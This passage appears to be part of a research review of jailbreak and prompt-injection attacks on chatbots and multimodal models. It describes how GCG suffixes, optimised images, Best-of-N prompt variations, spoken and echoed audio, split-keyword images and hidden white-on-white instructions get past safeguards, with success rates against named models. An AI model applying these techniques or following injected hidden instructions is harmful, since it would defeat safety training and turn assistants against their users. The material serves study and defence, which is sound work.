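If an attack misses nearly nine out of ten solutions known to exist, its failure on a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot is safe. The puzzles couldn't show that Vicuna was unsafe either, because the team ran them only on GPT-2 to limit the computation needed for the brute-force search.

The image attacks provided better evidence of that. The team attacked the open vision-language models LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They started from random noise and used projected gradient descent to raise the probability of a chosen toxic reply. This worked every time on every model. LLaVA was the easiest to attack, needing changes between a fifth and a third as large as the others.

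LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both used Vicuna to write their answers, so a model that had resisted text attacks was vulnerable to pictures. The connecting layer passes a picture to Vicuna as vectors, so some sequences of vectors could make Vicuna misbehave, but nobody knew whether any real text would have the same effect. The researchers conjectured that an "improved NLP optimization attack may be able to induce harmful output" from text-only chatbots too. (NLP stands for natural language processing.)

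### Searching for the right string of tokens

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues confirmed the conjecture in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers, so they may already have had reason to think a better attack was achievable.

The new attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a forbidden request. It tries to make the chatbot begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The search minimises this loss:

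L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + added string)

The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the opening has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the whole opening has a probability of about 0.001. Raising each token's probability to 0.95 brings the probability of the opening to about 0.6, so an attacker can make the opening much more likely through many modest improvements.

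A 20-token string allows about 640,000 single-token swaps if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and testing them all would take too long. GCG uses the same gradient estimate as HotFlip to shortlist the 256 most promising replacements at each position. That estimate can be wrong, so GCG runs the model on 512 shortlisted swaps chosen at random. It keeps the best one and repeats the process for up to 500 rounds.

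GCG is largely based on an earlier method, AutoPrompt. Both shortlist swaps and test them, but AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance for each round, while GCG compares swaps across the whole string. This small change raised the success rate for making Vicuna produce an exact harmful sentence from 25% to 88%. On Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta, the rate rose from 3% to 57%.

Zou and colleagues discuss why nobody had managed this sooner. Earlier researchers had mostly attacked text classifiers, where the altered text must keep its meaning. Jailbreaks don't have this requirement, because a chatbot should refuse to help with a crime whatever text is added, so the attacker can use gibberish.

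To make one string work on many requests, the researchers summed the loss over 25 requests, adding each new request only after the string worked on the earlier ones. They also summed the loss over two sizes of Vicuna and, for one string, two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested the strings on commercial chatbots, using 388 new requests. The results below are for the chatbots' 2023 versions.

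| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a string built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| With a string built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| With several strings, tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, an attack counts as a success if any of the strings worked, so an attacker with only one string would have succeeded less often. For PaLM 2, the researchers also generated eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

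GPT-3.5 may have been especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. In image research, attacks transfer unusually well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. None of the models used to develop the attacks was such a copy of Claude 2, and Zou and colleagues also suspected that a separate filter was blocking some requests before they reached it. Claude 2's 2.1% attack success rate may therefore have little to do with its refusal training.

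Searching for longer didn't always help. In one run, the loss on the open models fell throughout all 500 rounds, but success on the commercial models rose only during the first half and then declined. The string was becoming too specialised to the open models used to build it, much as Wallace and colleagues' trigger words had in 2019.

### One image for many requests

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) first appeared in June 2023, before GCG. Qi, Huang and colleagues adjusted a single image until MiniGPT-4 assigned a high probability to 66 insulting sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general. They then showed the model that image together with 40 harmful requests, some on subjects the sentences did not mention. The table gives the share of replies that complied.

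| Kind of request | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence or crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The image, optimised on only a few dozen hateful sentences, made the model repeat the insults and also made it more willing to help with crimes and disinformation. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising part of its input and leaving its parameters unchanged.

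MiniGPT-4 was not well protected to begin with, since it complied with about half of the requests about violence when given an ordinary picture of a panda. The comparison with text also favours the image attack, because Qi and colleagues used a text method that predates GCG. That method needed about 12 times as much computing as the image attack, yet it made the model less likely to comply with requests about violence. They warned that better text methods might narrow the gap.

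According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI cited their work in its safety report on GPT-4V, its first widely available vision-language model. They say OpenAI also confirmed similar problems in its own tests and added protections.

The images also seemed to transfer to other models. An image built on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, and from 9% to 18% on a version of LLaVA that uses Llama 2. But these figures are for only the strongest of several images for each pair of models. Toxic language is also easier to produce than a useful answer to a dangerous request.

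### Images that worked on only one model

By 2024, there were good reasons to expect image jailbreaks to transfer between models, because altered photographs transferred between classifiers and GCG strings transferred between chatbots. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used Claude 3 Opus to judge whether each reply was both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

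Every image jailbroke the model it targeted, usually within 500 steps, but none jailbroke any other model, even one that shared an image encoder or a language model with the target. Zou and colleagues had built their text strings on several models at once, so Schaeffer and colleagues built images on groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, which suggests an explanation. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible values. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, has far more:

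256^(512 × 512 × 3) ≈ 10^1,900,000

An image gives an optimiser so much freedom that it may exploit a separate quirk in each of the eight models and never find a weakness they share with others. A short string offers less room for this. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore thought that adding more models would not be enough, and that attackers might need to restrict what the image could look like.

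They also tested targets that were almost identical to the attacked model, including some with the same starting parameters but extra training data. On these models, the image raised the share of replies that were both harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. More training on the same data also weakened the effect. An image built against a model trained for one pass through the data produced such replies about 40% of the time after three passes, when the rate without an attack was already about 30%.

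One small change in training prevented transfer completely. Some developers train the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model by itself before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images built on a model trained jointly from the start failed on an otherwise identical model whose connecting layer was first trained separately. The only other success came from attacking eight models closely related to the target at once. This worked almost as well as attacking the target itself, unless the target's connecting layer had first been trained separately.

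A company that keeps its model private gets some protection from these attacks, but a company that slightly adapts a public model may get much less. An attacker can download the public model, and perhaps several other adaptations of it, and use them to build an attack image. A company that uses an open model unchanged gets no protection, because the attacker can build the image on the same model.

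Most of these models combine an image encoder with a separately trained language model. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, which Meta trained on images and text together from the start. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list, so its image tokens, like text tokens, can take only certain values. Gradients can't pass through this conversion, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate it smoothly and calculated gradients through that network instead.

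A single image made the smaller Chameleon model comply with 72.5% of requests that the researchers had not used to build it, while the best GCG text string worked on 50%. The image figure probably overstates the danger, because in a test with a separate image for each request, images built in the same way stopped working when the researchers restored Chameleon's normal conversion step. Images built with a different approximation still worked on 47.5% of requests.

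None of the images worked on the larger Chameleon model. On LLaVA-1.6, they raised the success rate from 8.8% to 10%, or one more request out of 80, while a GCG text string built on the smaller Chameleon raised it to 41.3%. Text strings were also unreliable, however. One built with 20 training requests instead of 10 succeeded only 7.5% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, slightly worse than no attack, and no string exceeded 6.3% on the larger Chameleon.

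### Shared inputs and private representations

In October 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, who had both worked on the 2024 study, returned to the question of why images that broke every model they targeted failed on almost all others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish between two kinds of attack. A data-space attack changes something that every model receives in the same form, such as the words of a request. A representation-space attack changes the numbers inside a model, which each model arranges in its own way. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but that representation-space attacks can do so only if the models arrange their numbers similarly.

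Suppose one network turns an input into the internal numbers (2, 5) and outputs the first, 2. Another network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (5, 2), and outputs the second. The two networks always give the same answer, so if an attacker changes the input in a way that makes the first network output 3, the second must also output 3. But if the attacker instead adds 1 to the first internal number of each network, the first network outputs 3 and the second still outputs 2.

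The general proof uses the same idea. The first network turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. This is written as w · φ(x). The second network mixes the internal numbers with a reversible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to match. Its internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, so its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

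The outputs are equal for every input, including one that an attacker has altered, so a data-space attack transfers perfectly. Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers:

Change in the first network's output = w · δ

Change in the second network's output = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · Qδ

These are equal only if the two arrangements happen to line up. To see how likely that is, Gupta and colleagues take Q to be a random rotation or reflection. The strongest attack of a given size on the first network points in the direction of w. The transfer ratio R, which is the share of the attack's effect that reaches the second network, is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.

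In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, where the cosine is zero. The ratio R has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√H, and for large H it closely follows a bell curve. The average distance from zero on a bell curve is √(2/π) standard deviations, so

average |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, the number of values the smaller Chameleon uses to represent each token, this is √(2/(π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012. An attack that changes the first network's output by 100 units would typically change the second network's output by about 1.2 units, and half the time the change would be in the wrong direction. The paper's upper limit implies that, at this size, the chance of at least a tenth of the effect carrying over is less than three in a billion.

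Image jailbreaks are hard to classify. Gupta and colleagues argue that they are more like changes to a language model's internal numbers than data-space attacks, even though the attacker changes a picture's pixels and every model receives the same pixels. Their reason is that the language model inside a vision-language model learned from text, and pictures reach it through a connecting layer that differs from model to model.

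The analogy is reasonable, but the proof doesn't establish it. The first half of the proof implies that if two vision-language models computed the same function, every image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them. Since the image jailbreaks don't transfer, the models must respond differently to strange images, and the proof can't explain why they differ more on images than on text.

An attack may not transfer even between systems that take the same input. Abdullah and colleagues' hidden voice commands changed the recording itself and still failed to transfer between copies of DeepSpeech.

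### Testing the explanation

Gupta and colleagues first tested their idea on image classifiers, where ordinary adversarial examples are known to transfer. They trained ten networks of the same design on the same small photographs, changing only the random starting point. They looked for a single change that would make a network classify pictures from one category as another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not attacked, but changes to the numbers inside one network rarely worked on another. The few exceptions mostly came from changes to the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. Building the attack on up to seven networks at once made no clear difference.

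This is the cleanest of their experiments, because the task and the networks stayed the same and only the place of the attack changed.

Researchers attacked language models with soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that a developer feeds straight into a model in place of words. The vectors need not match any real token. Soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were built on, although success varied a lot between attempts. They almost never worked on independently developed models, while GCG strings, which are made of real tokens, had transferred between different companies' models.

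The researchers then made 13 closely related models by training one Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saving copies along the way. Soft prompts transferred well between these models. Their internal representations had an average similarity above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. This fits the theory, but the related models also behave in nearly the same way, so the experiment can't show that similar representations make the attack transfer.

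The researchers also built GCG strings on pairs of vision-language models and tried each string on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the source and target models shared a language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. The test included no images, however, so it mainly confirms that text attacks transfer between the language models inside these systems.

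In a more informative test, Gupta and colleagues fed the same 100 ordinary images to different models and found that no two models had similar internal numbers just after the connecting layer. When they attacked those numbers directly, skipping the image encoder and the connecting layer, the attacks did transfer. This suggests that the layer was preventing transfer, which agrees with the earlier finding that training the layer separately was enough to stop an image from working. However, an ordinary user can't carry out this attack, because a chatbot accepts images but not the numbers its connecting layer produces.

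The study covers only models that join a separate image encoder to a language model. Gupta and colleagues think the same explanation applies to Chameleon but did not test it.

### Have any image jailbreaks transferred?

In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu and colleagues (2024) reported that images built on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke other models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubted this result because Niu's team had counted any reply that did not start with a standard refusal as a success, so even nonsense could count. Niu's team also had not measured how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA one of the example requests with no image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer.

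Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to the requests without an image. They built each attack image using three models and tested it on a fourth. One version of the attack pushed the models towards a single agreeing phrase, and another pushed them towards several. The table shows the share of unsafe replies from the fourth model.

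| Model left out | No image | Image, one phrase | Image, several phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 31.4% | 32.2% |

Only LLaVA clearly became less safe, and it was already the least safe of the four. A simple text trick, starting the reply with an agreeing phrase, reached 45.3% on the same model. The comparison also lacks a test with an ordinary picture, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the attack, since any picture might make LLaVA somewhat less safe. The result is better evidence that one model was weakly protected than that one image can work across models, even though the same method reached up to 93% on a model it targeted directly.

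Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that earlier attack images failed on other models because they were too closely fitted to the model used to produce them. Their method, UltraBreak, randomly rotates, resizes and moves the pattern during the search so that the pattern can't depend on exact pixel positions. It also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which encourages larger shapes that sometimes resemble letters, and it rewards replies with the right meaning instead of requiring exact words.

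Cui and colleagues built their images using a single open model and tested them on others, including small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They report that UltraBreak did substantially better on average than earlier gradient-based attacks. UltraBreak restricts the images in the kind of way that Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested might be necessary. The result also fits Gupta and colleagues' theory if different models recognise shapes and letters in similar ways, since the image would then contain something the models share. If these results hold up, the attacks of 2024 failed partly because of weaknesses in the attacks themselves, which had also made Vicuna appear resistant to text attacks in 2023.

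Attacks that only make a model misread an image transfer more easily than jailbreaks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) builds on this work and cites a 2025 paper reporting more than 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In an earlier review, Schaeffer and colleagues listed four papers that reported clear transfer. Three of them tried to make models describe images wrongly or produce a chosen description, although one of those three also tested jailbreaks. Misreading attacks may transfer more easily because they have to fool only the part of the model that recognises images. A jailbreak image must also get the language model to produce text it would otherwise refuse to produce.

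A company can't assume that image jailbreaks will stay confined to one model. Gupta and colleagues point to research suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If so, attacks on those representations could begin to transfer between models from different companies. Something similar happened in speech recognition, where hidden phrases transferred more easily between recognisers once they used self-supervised learning.

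## Text jailbreaks recast as pictures and speech, 2024–2026

Pixel noise that jailbreaks one vision-language model rarely works on another, but attackers can more easily save the text of a forbidden request as an image or read it aloud. This changes only the request's format, so they don't need gradients or access to the model's internals.

### Asking the same thing thousands of times

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used one procedure for text, images and audio. The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent the model randomly altered versions of each one until it gave a harmful answer or they reached their limit on attempts. For text, they scrambled letters and changed capitals. For images, they drew the request in random fonts, sizes, colours and positions, and told the model to follow the instructions in the picture.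 For audio, people read the requests aloud, and the researchers varied the speed, pitch and volume of the recordings and added background sounds.

The limit was 10,000 versions for text and 7,200 for images and audio. These are the success rates on three companies' 2024 models:

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Realtime version for audio) | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | No audio input |
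| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Text attacks were allowed more versions than image attacks, but that doesn't explain the gap between them, since text had already reached an 87% success rate on GPT-4o after 7,200 versions. Audio was less consistent. It worked better than text on Gemini 1.5 Pro and worse on GPT-4o, so a tester couldn't have ranked the modalities once and applied the ranking to every model.

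The rates are high partly because the researchers counted any answer with information relevant to the request as a success, even if it was incomplete. They also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker would. But a single plain request succeeded only 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Trying 100 versions of each request was enough to reach a 50% success rate on GPT-4o, and cost $9.

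Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so sending the same request again can produce a different answer. Altering the request makes the answers vary more. After 500 tries with audio, altered recordings had succeeded on 3 times as many requests as unaltered ones on GPT-4o, and on 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. But when the researchers sent the successful inputs again, they produced harmful answers only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The researchers found no clear link between the kind of alteration and the kind of request it helped with.

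Hughes and colleagues tried many other audio attacks without success and concluded that effective ones were hard to find. But playing a spoken passage before each request raised the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 59% to 87%. GPT-4o wrote the passage to weaken a model's refusals, and speech software read it aloud.

### How success grows with the number of tries

The results for most models and modalities roughly follow one curve:

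−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, N is the number of tries, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. A convenient example uses a = 3 and b = 0.3, the values from which the researchers started their fitting. With one try, −log(ASR) is 3, so the success rate is e^(−3), or about 5%. With ten tries:

−log(ASR) = 3 × 10^(−0.3) ≈ 1.5

ASR ≈ e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

Since 10^(−0.3) is about one half, each tenfold increase in tries halves −log(ASR), which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. A 5% success rate on one try therefore rises to 22% after 10 tries, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000.

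The success rate rises slowly with more tries. If every try had a 5% chance of success on every request, 100 tries would be enough for more than 99% of requests. The actual rise is slower, probably because some requests succeed quickly while others fail thousands of times. Hughes and colleagues found that the same requests tended to be difficult on different models.

They also fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate at the full limit. The average error was 4.6 percentage points overall, with 4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. The predictions were too low for models that ended with high success rates.

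After seeing only a tenth of the attempts, a developer can use this to estimate what a patient attacker would achieve. But b was similar for many models while a varied widely, so the developer still has to make some attempts on each model and in each modality. The curve can't predict how well attacks will work with an untested kind of input.

### Why a jailbreak written for text also works in speech

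In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when speech software reads a text jailbreak to an omni-model. They expected the jailbreak to keep working because of how these models are trained. Developers usually first train the audio encoder while leaving the language model fixed, so the encoder learns to turn speech into vectors that the language model can already handle. They then train the two together. If this goes well, a spoken sentence and its typed version produce nearly the same vectors in the later layers, and the model responds to both in the same way. "Alignment" in the title refers to this match between speech and text, and the "curse" is that a closer match lets more of the weaknesses in text carry over to speech.

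Chen and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let P_text and P_audio be the distributions of internal numbers that a set of jailbreaks produces when typed and when spoken. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and has no upper limit. The theorem says:

if KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) ≤ δ, then |audio success rate − text success rate| ≤ √(δ/2)

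The same later layers process both inputs, so they can't create a difference that wasn't already there. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions.

If δ = 0.02, then √(0.02/2) = √0.01 = 0.1, so the two success rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A jailbreak that works 84% of the time in text must then work at least 74% of the time in speech. The limit loosens quickly as δ grows, reaching 71 points at δ = 1, and it rules out nothing once δ reaches 2. Older voice assistants transcribe speech and pass only the transcript to a language model. If the transcript is perfect, δ is zero and every text jailbreak carries over.

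The researchers estimated the divergence for three text jailbreaks on two open models. PAP uses persuasion, AutoDAN-Turbo searches for strategies automatically, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and puts it inside another task. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how specific and convincing the harmful answers were. The theorem's limit also applies to the average of such scores.

| Model | Jailbreak | Estimated divergence | Largest gap allowed | Text score | Audio score | Actual gap |
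|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

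The jailbreaks lost much more of their effect on InteractiveOmni, where speech and text diverged widely, than on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. ReNeLLM relies on detailed formatting, which speech software garbles, and this may explain its high divergence on both models. But divergence is a poor guide to how much a jailbreak's score drops. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM's divergence was 15 times AutoDAN-Turbo's, yet their scores fell by almost the same amount. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the drop, and Chen and colleagues say that a close match between speech and text is sufficient for a jailbreak to carry over but may not be the only cause.

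### Spoken text against attacks designed for audio

Chen and colleagues then compared spoken text jailbreaks with attacks designed for audio, using 100 harmful requests and five omni-models, including a 2025 audio version of GPT-4o. Plain requests averaged 0.04 when typed and 0.05 when spoken, so the models' basic refusals worked in both forms. The text jailbreaks averaged lower in speech than in text. PAP fell from 0.82 to 0.70, AutoDAN-Turbo from 0.87 to 0.61, and ReNeLLM from 0.71 to 0.45.

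The two best specialised audio attacks, one that spells out harmful words letter by letter and one that stages a dialogue, each averaged 0.62. Among the text jailbreaks converted to speech, only PAP clearly beat them, while AutoDAN-Turbo did about as well and ReNeLLM did worse. But the spoken jailbreaks required no skill with audio, and both specialised attacks also needed access to the model's text input. An attacker with that access could have done better by typing a jailbreak.

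Many voice assistants have no text input. To imitate an attack on one, the researchers developed jailbreaks on Qwen3-Omni, kept those that scored at least 0.75, and sent spoken versions to four other models. PAP averaged 0.71, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58 and ReNeLLM 0.48. Two audio-only attacks did much worse when aimed directly at the same models. Editing the recording's sound averaged 0.21, and VoiceJailbreak, which places the request in a story, averaged 0.27.

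That comparison favours the text jailbreaks, because they had already worked on one model, while the audio attacks were tried on every request. But PAP scored 0.81 on GPT-4o's audio version, whose internals the attackers could not see, so hiding a model's internals and removing its text input gave little protection. Unlike pixel noise, spoken words carry the same meaning to every model that understands English.

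Even an attack that starts from noise can apparently end up using words, though the evidence comes from only one model. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) adapted Qi and colleagues' image jailbreak to SALMONN-7B, an open model that accepts audio. They optimised a recording's sound on the same 66 insulting sentences. When they examined how the model interpreted the result, they found first-person toxic speech that a human listener could not hear.

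Reading text jailbreaks aloud has since become a routine test. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that do this and others that vary tone, accent and emotion.

### Requests that fail in text but work with an echo

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) found large exceptions to the theorem's apparent implication that a model that is safe in text should also be safe in speech. The researchers, who work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security, tested seven models on three kinds of requests: general harmful requests, those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and those about the sexual exploitation of children. The models they tested with typed requests almost never complied.

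The most effective image attack was FigStep-Pro, which splits a harmful keyword across several small pictures. The earlier version, FigStep, put the whole request in one picture and worked 36% of the time on GPT-4V. Splitting the keyword got past that model's text detector and raised the rate to 70%. Spammers also cut up their pictures in 2006 to get past text detectors.

FigStep-Pro succeeded up to 89% of the time on Meta's Llama 4 models with requests about weapons of mass destruction. Adding an echo to spoken requests succeeded 75% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% on GPT-4o's audio version. Plain synthetic speech succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o's audio version and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

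The paper's results are uneven, although it describes the weakness as universal. No image method succeeded more than 24% of the time on GPT-4o or GLM-4.5V, a Chinese model. On general harmful requests, most audio changes succeeded less than 10% of the time. Speeding up the recording succeeded on 63% of the child-exploitation requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and on less than 25% with the other two audio models, but that test had only 30 requests. A chatbot judged each answer only as appropriate or inappropriate, so the success rates don't measure how dangerous the answers were.

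These results are compatible with the theorem, because it works in both directions. If a model represents a recording almost exactly as it represents the text, refusals carry over as well as jailbreaks. Suppose a model never complies with a typed request but complies 74% of the time when it hears the request with an echo. Then:

0.74 ≤ √(δ/2), so δ ≥ 2 × 0.74² ≈ 1.1

The echo must have produced a divergence of at least 1.1 between the recording and the text, more than 50 times what Chen and colleagues estimated for PAP on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. This is only an illustration, because the text and audio results for GPT-4o came from different versions of the model. The recording was still clear enough for the model to understand, but it may have sounded unlike anything in the safety training. A text jailbreak that is read aloud clearly relies on the closeness of speech and text, while an echo relies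 on cases where the two are further apart and the developer has trained refusals less thoroughly. The same echo rarely worked on general harmful requests, which suggests the training covered some subjects better than others.

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, isolated the effect of sound more cleanly by changing only how the requests were spoken. Qwen2-Audio, an open model, gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests spoken in a neutral voice, 32 in a fast one, 35 in an angry one and 38 in a panicked one. Putting the emotion into the written words had much less effect. GPT-4o was more resistant, with only 15 requests succeeding in at least one of six deliveries.

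Developers had some warning. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its 2024 safety report on the model, described audio as a source of new risks. OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and poor recordings made the model's safeguards less robust, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of an echo more than a year later.

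### Where the rates stand in late 2026

Leading models now refuse most plain harmful requests in any form. *MUSE* (2026) sent 200 of them to several models as single messages:

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% refused | 96% | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% refused | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% refused | 97% | 95% | 94% |

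Jailbreaks still succeed, at rates that depend heavily on the model. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested fixed, single-message attacks in several languages and modalities. The attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.7% on GPT-5, 33.4% on Qwen Omni and 41.2% on Mistral's Pixtral Large. The rate for Claude had barely changed from 10.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where Best-of-N had reached 78% with text prompts.

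*PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of attacks on vision-language models, found that writing text inside images was still an effective attack in June. Claude Opus models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally robust, and GPT models were less so. Models also have difficulty recognising harm that depends on cultural context. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 92% of the time on tests combining images and text, but some scores on harmful memes were as low as 44%.

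OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) reports progress on voice safety, comparing GPT-Live-1 with the model behind OpenAI's earlier voice mode. The share of safe answers rose from 63% to 97% on synthetic spoken requests about illegal behaviour, and from 74% to 97% on real users' recordings about the same subject. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases or subjects that the earlier model had handled badly. OpenAI also had testers try distorting the audio, but the card gives no success rate.

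OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's safety report, gives scores for disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. Without the extra filters in the finished product, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time on self-harm, 95% on extremism, and 99% on hate and erotic content. The tests use difficult requests, which are easier for a model to handle than someone who keeps trying to jailbreak it.

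The voice and image figures from July and August are recent, but newer models have already replaced the ones they describe. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described that model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists reports on GPT-Live-1.1 and on October updates to other GPT-6 models.

Single-message tests also understate what a persistent attacker could do. If success still grew as in the example with b = 0.3, an 11.3% rate on the first try would become about 34% after ten tries and 58% after a hundred. But a company can make repeated tries harder. Hughes and colleagues could send thousands of versions of the same request, whereas OpenAI's voice system checks conversations as they happen and can end a call in higher-risk cases.

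## Hidden instructions in pages, images and sound, 2019–2026

Unlike most jailbreaks, which users carry out themselves, a prompt injection makes the user the victim. A user who noticed the planted instructions could stop the assistant, so attackers look for content that the assistant processes but a person doesn't see or hear.

Long before chatbots existed, website owners exploited this difference by filling pages with popular search words in white letters on a white background. Search engines counted these words, but visitors never saw them. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that white-on-white text has now appeared in a US court filing.

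### From search words to instructions

Hidden words on a web page could only make a search engine rank the page too highly, but an AI assistant may follow them as instructions. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues showed this in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through outside content. In one demonstration, invisible text on a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to get the user to reveal their name.

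Instructions hidden in images followed within months. In July 2023, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues hid instructions in images and sounds by computing small changes to them, but this required full access to open models. In October, Riley Goodside, who had publicised prompt injection in text a year earlier, showed that instructions could be hidden in an image with just a drawing program. He gave GPT-4V a picture that looked blank but contained off-white text on a white background. The model followed the hidden instructions, which were to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop instead of describing the text.

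These attacks work because a language model receives the user's request and the outside content in a single stream and cannot reliably separate instructions from material to be read. Hiding the text only keeps people from noticing it. In the web pages Unit 42 analysed for its March 2026 report, 37.8% of the injected prompts were visible, in some cases at the foot of the page, where few visitors look. A filter that removed only invisible text would have missed these.

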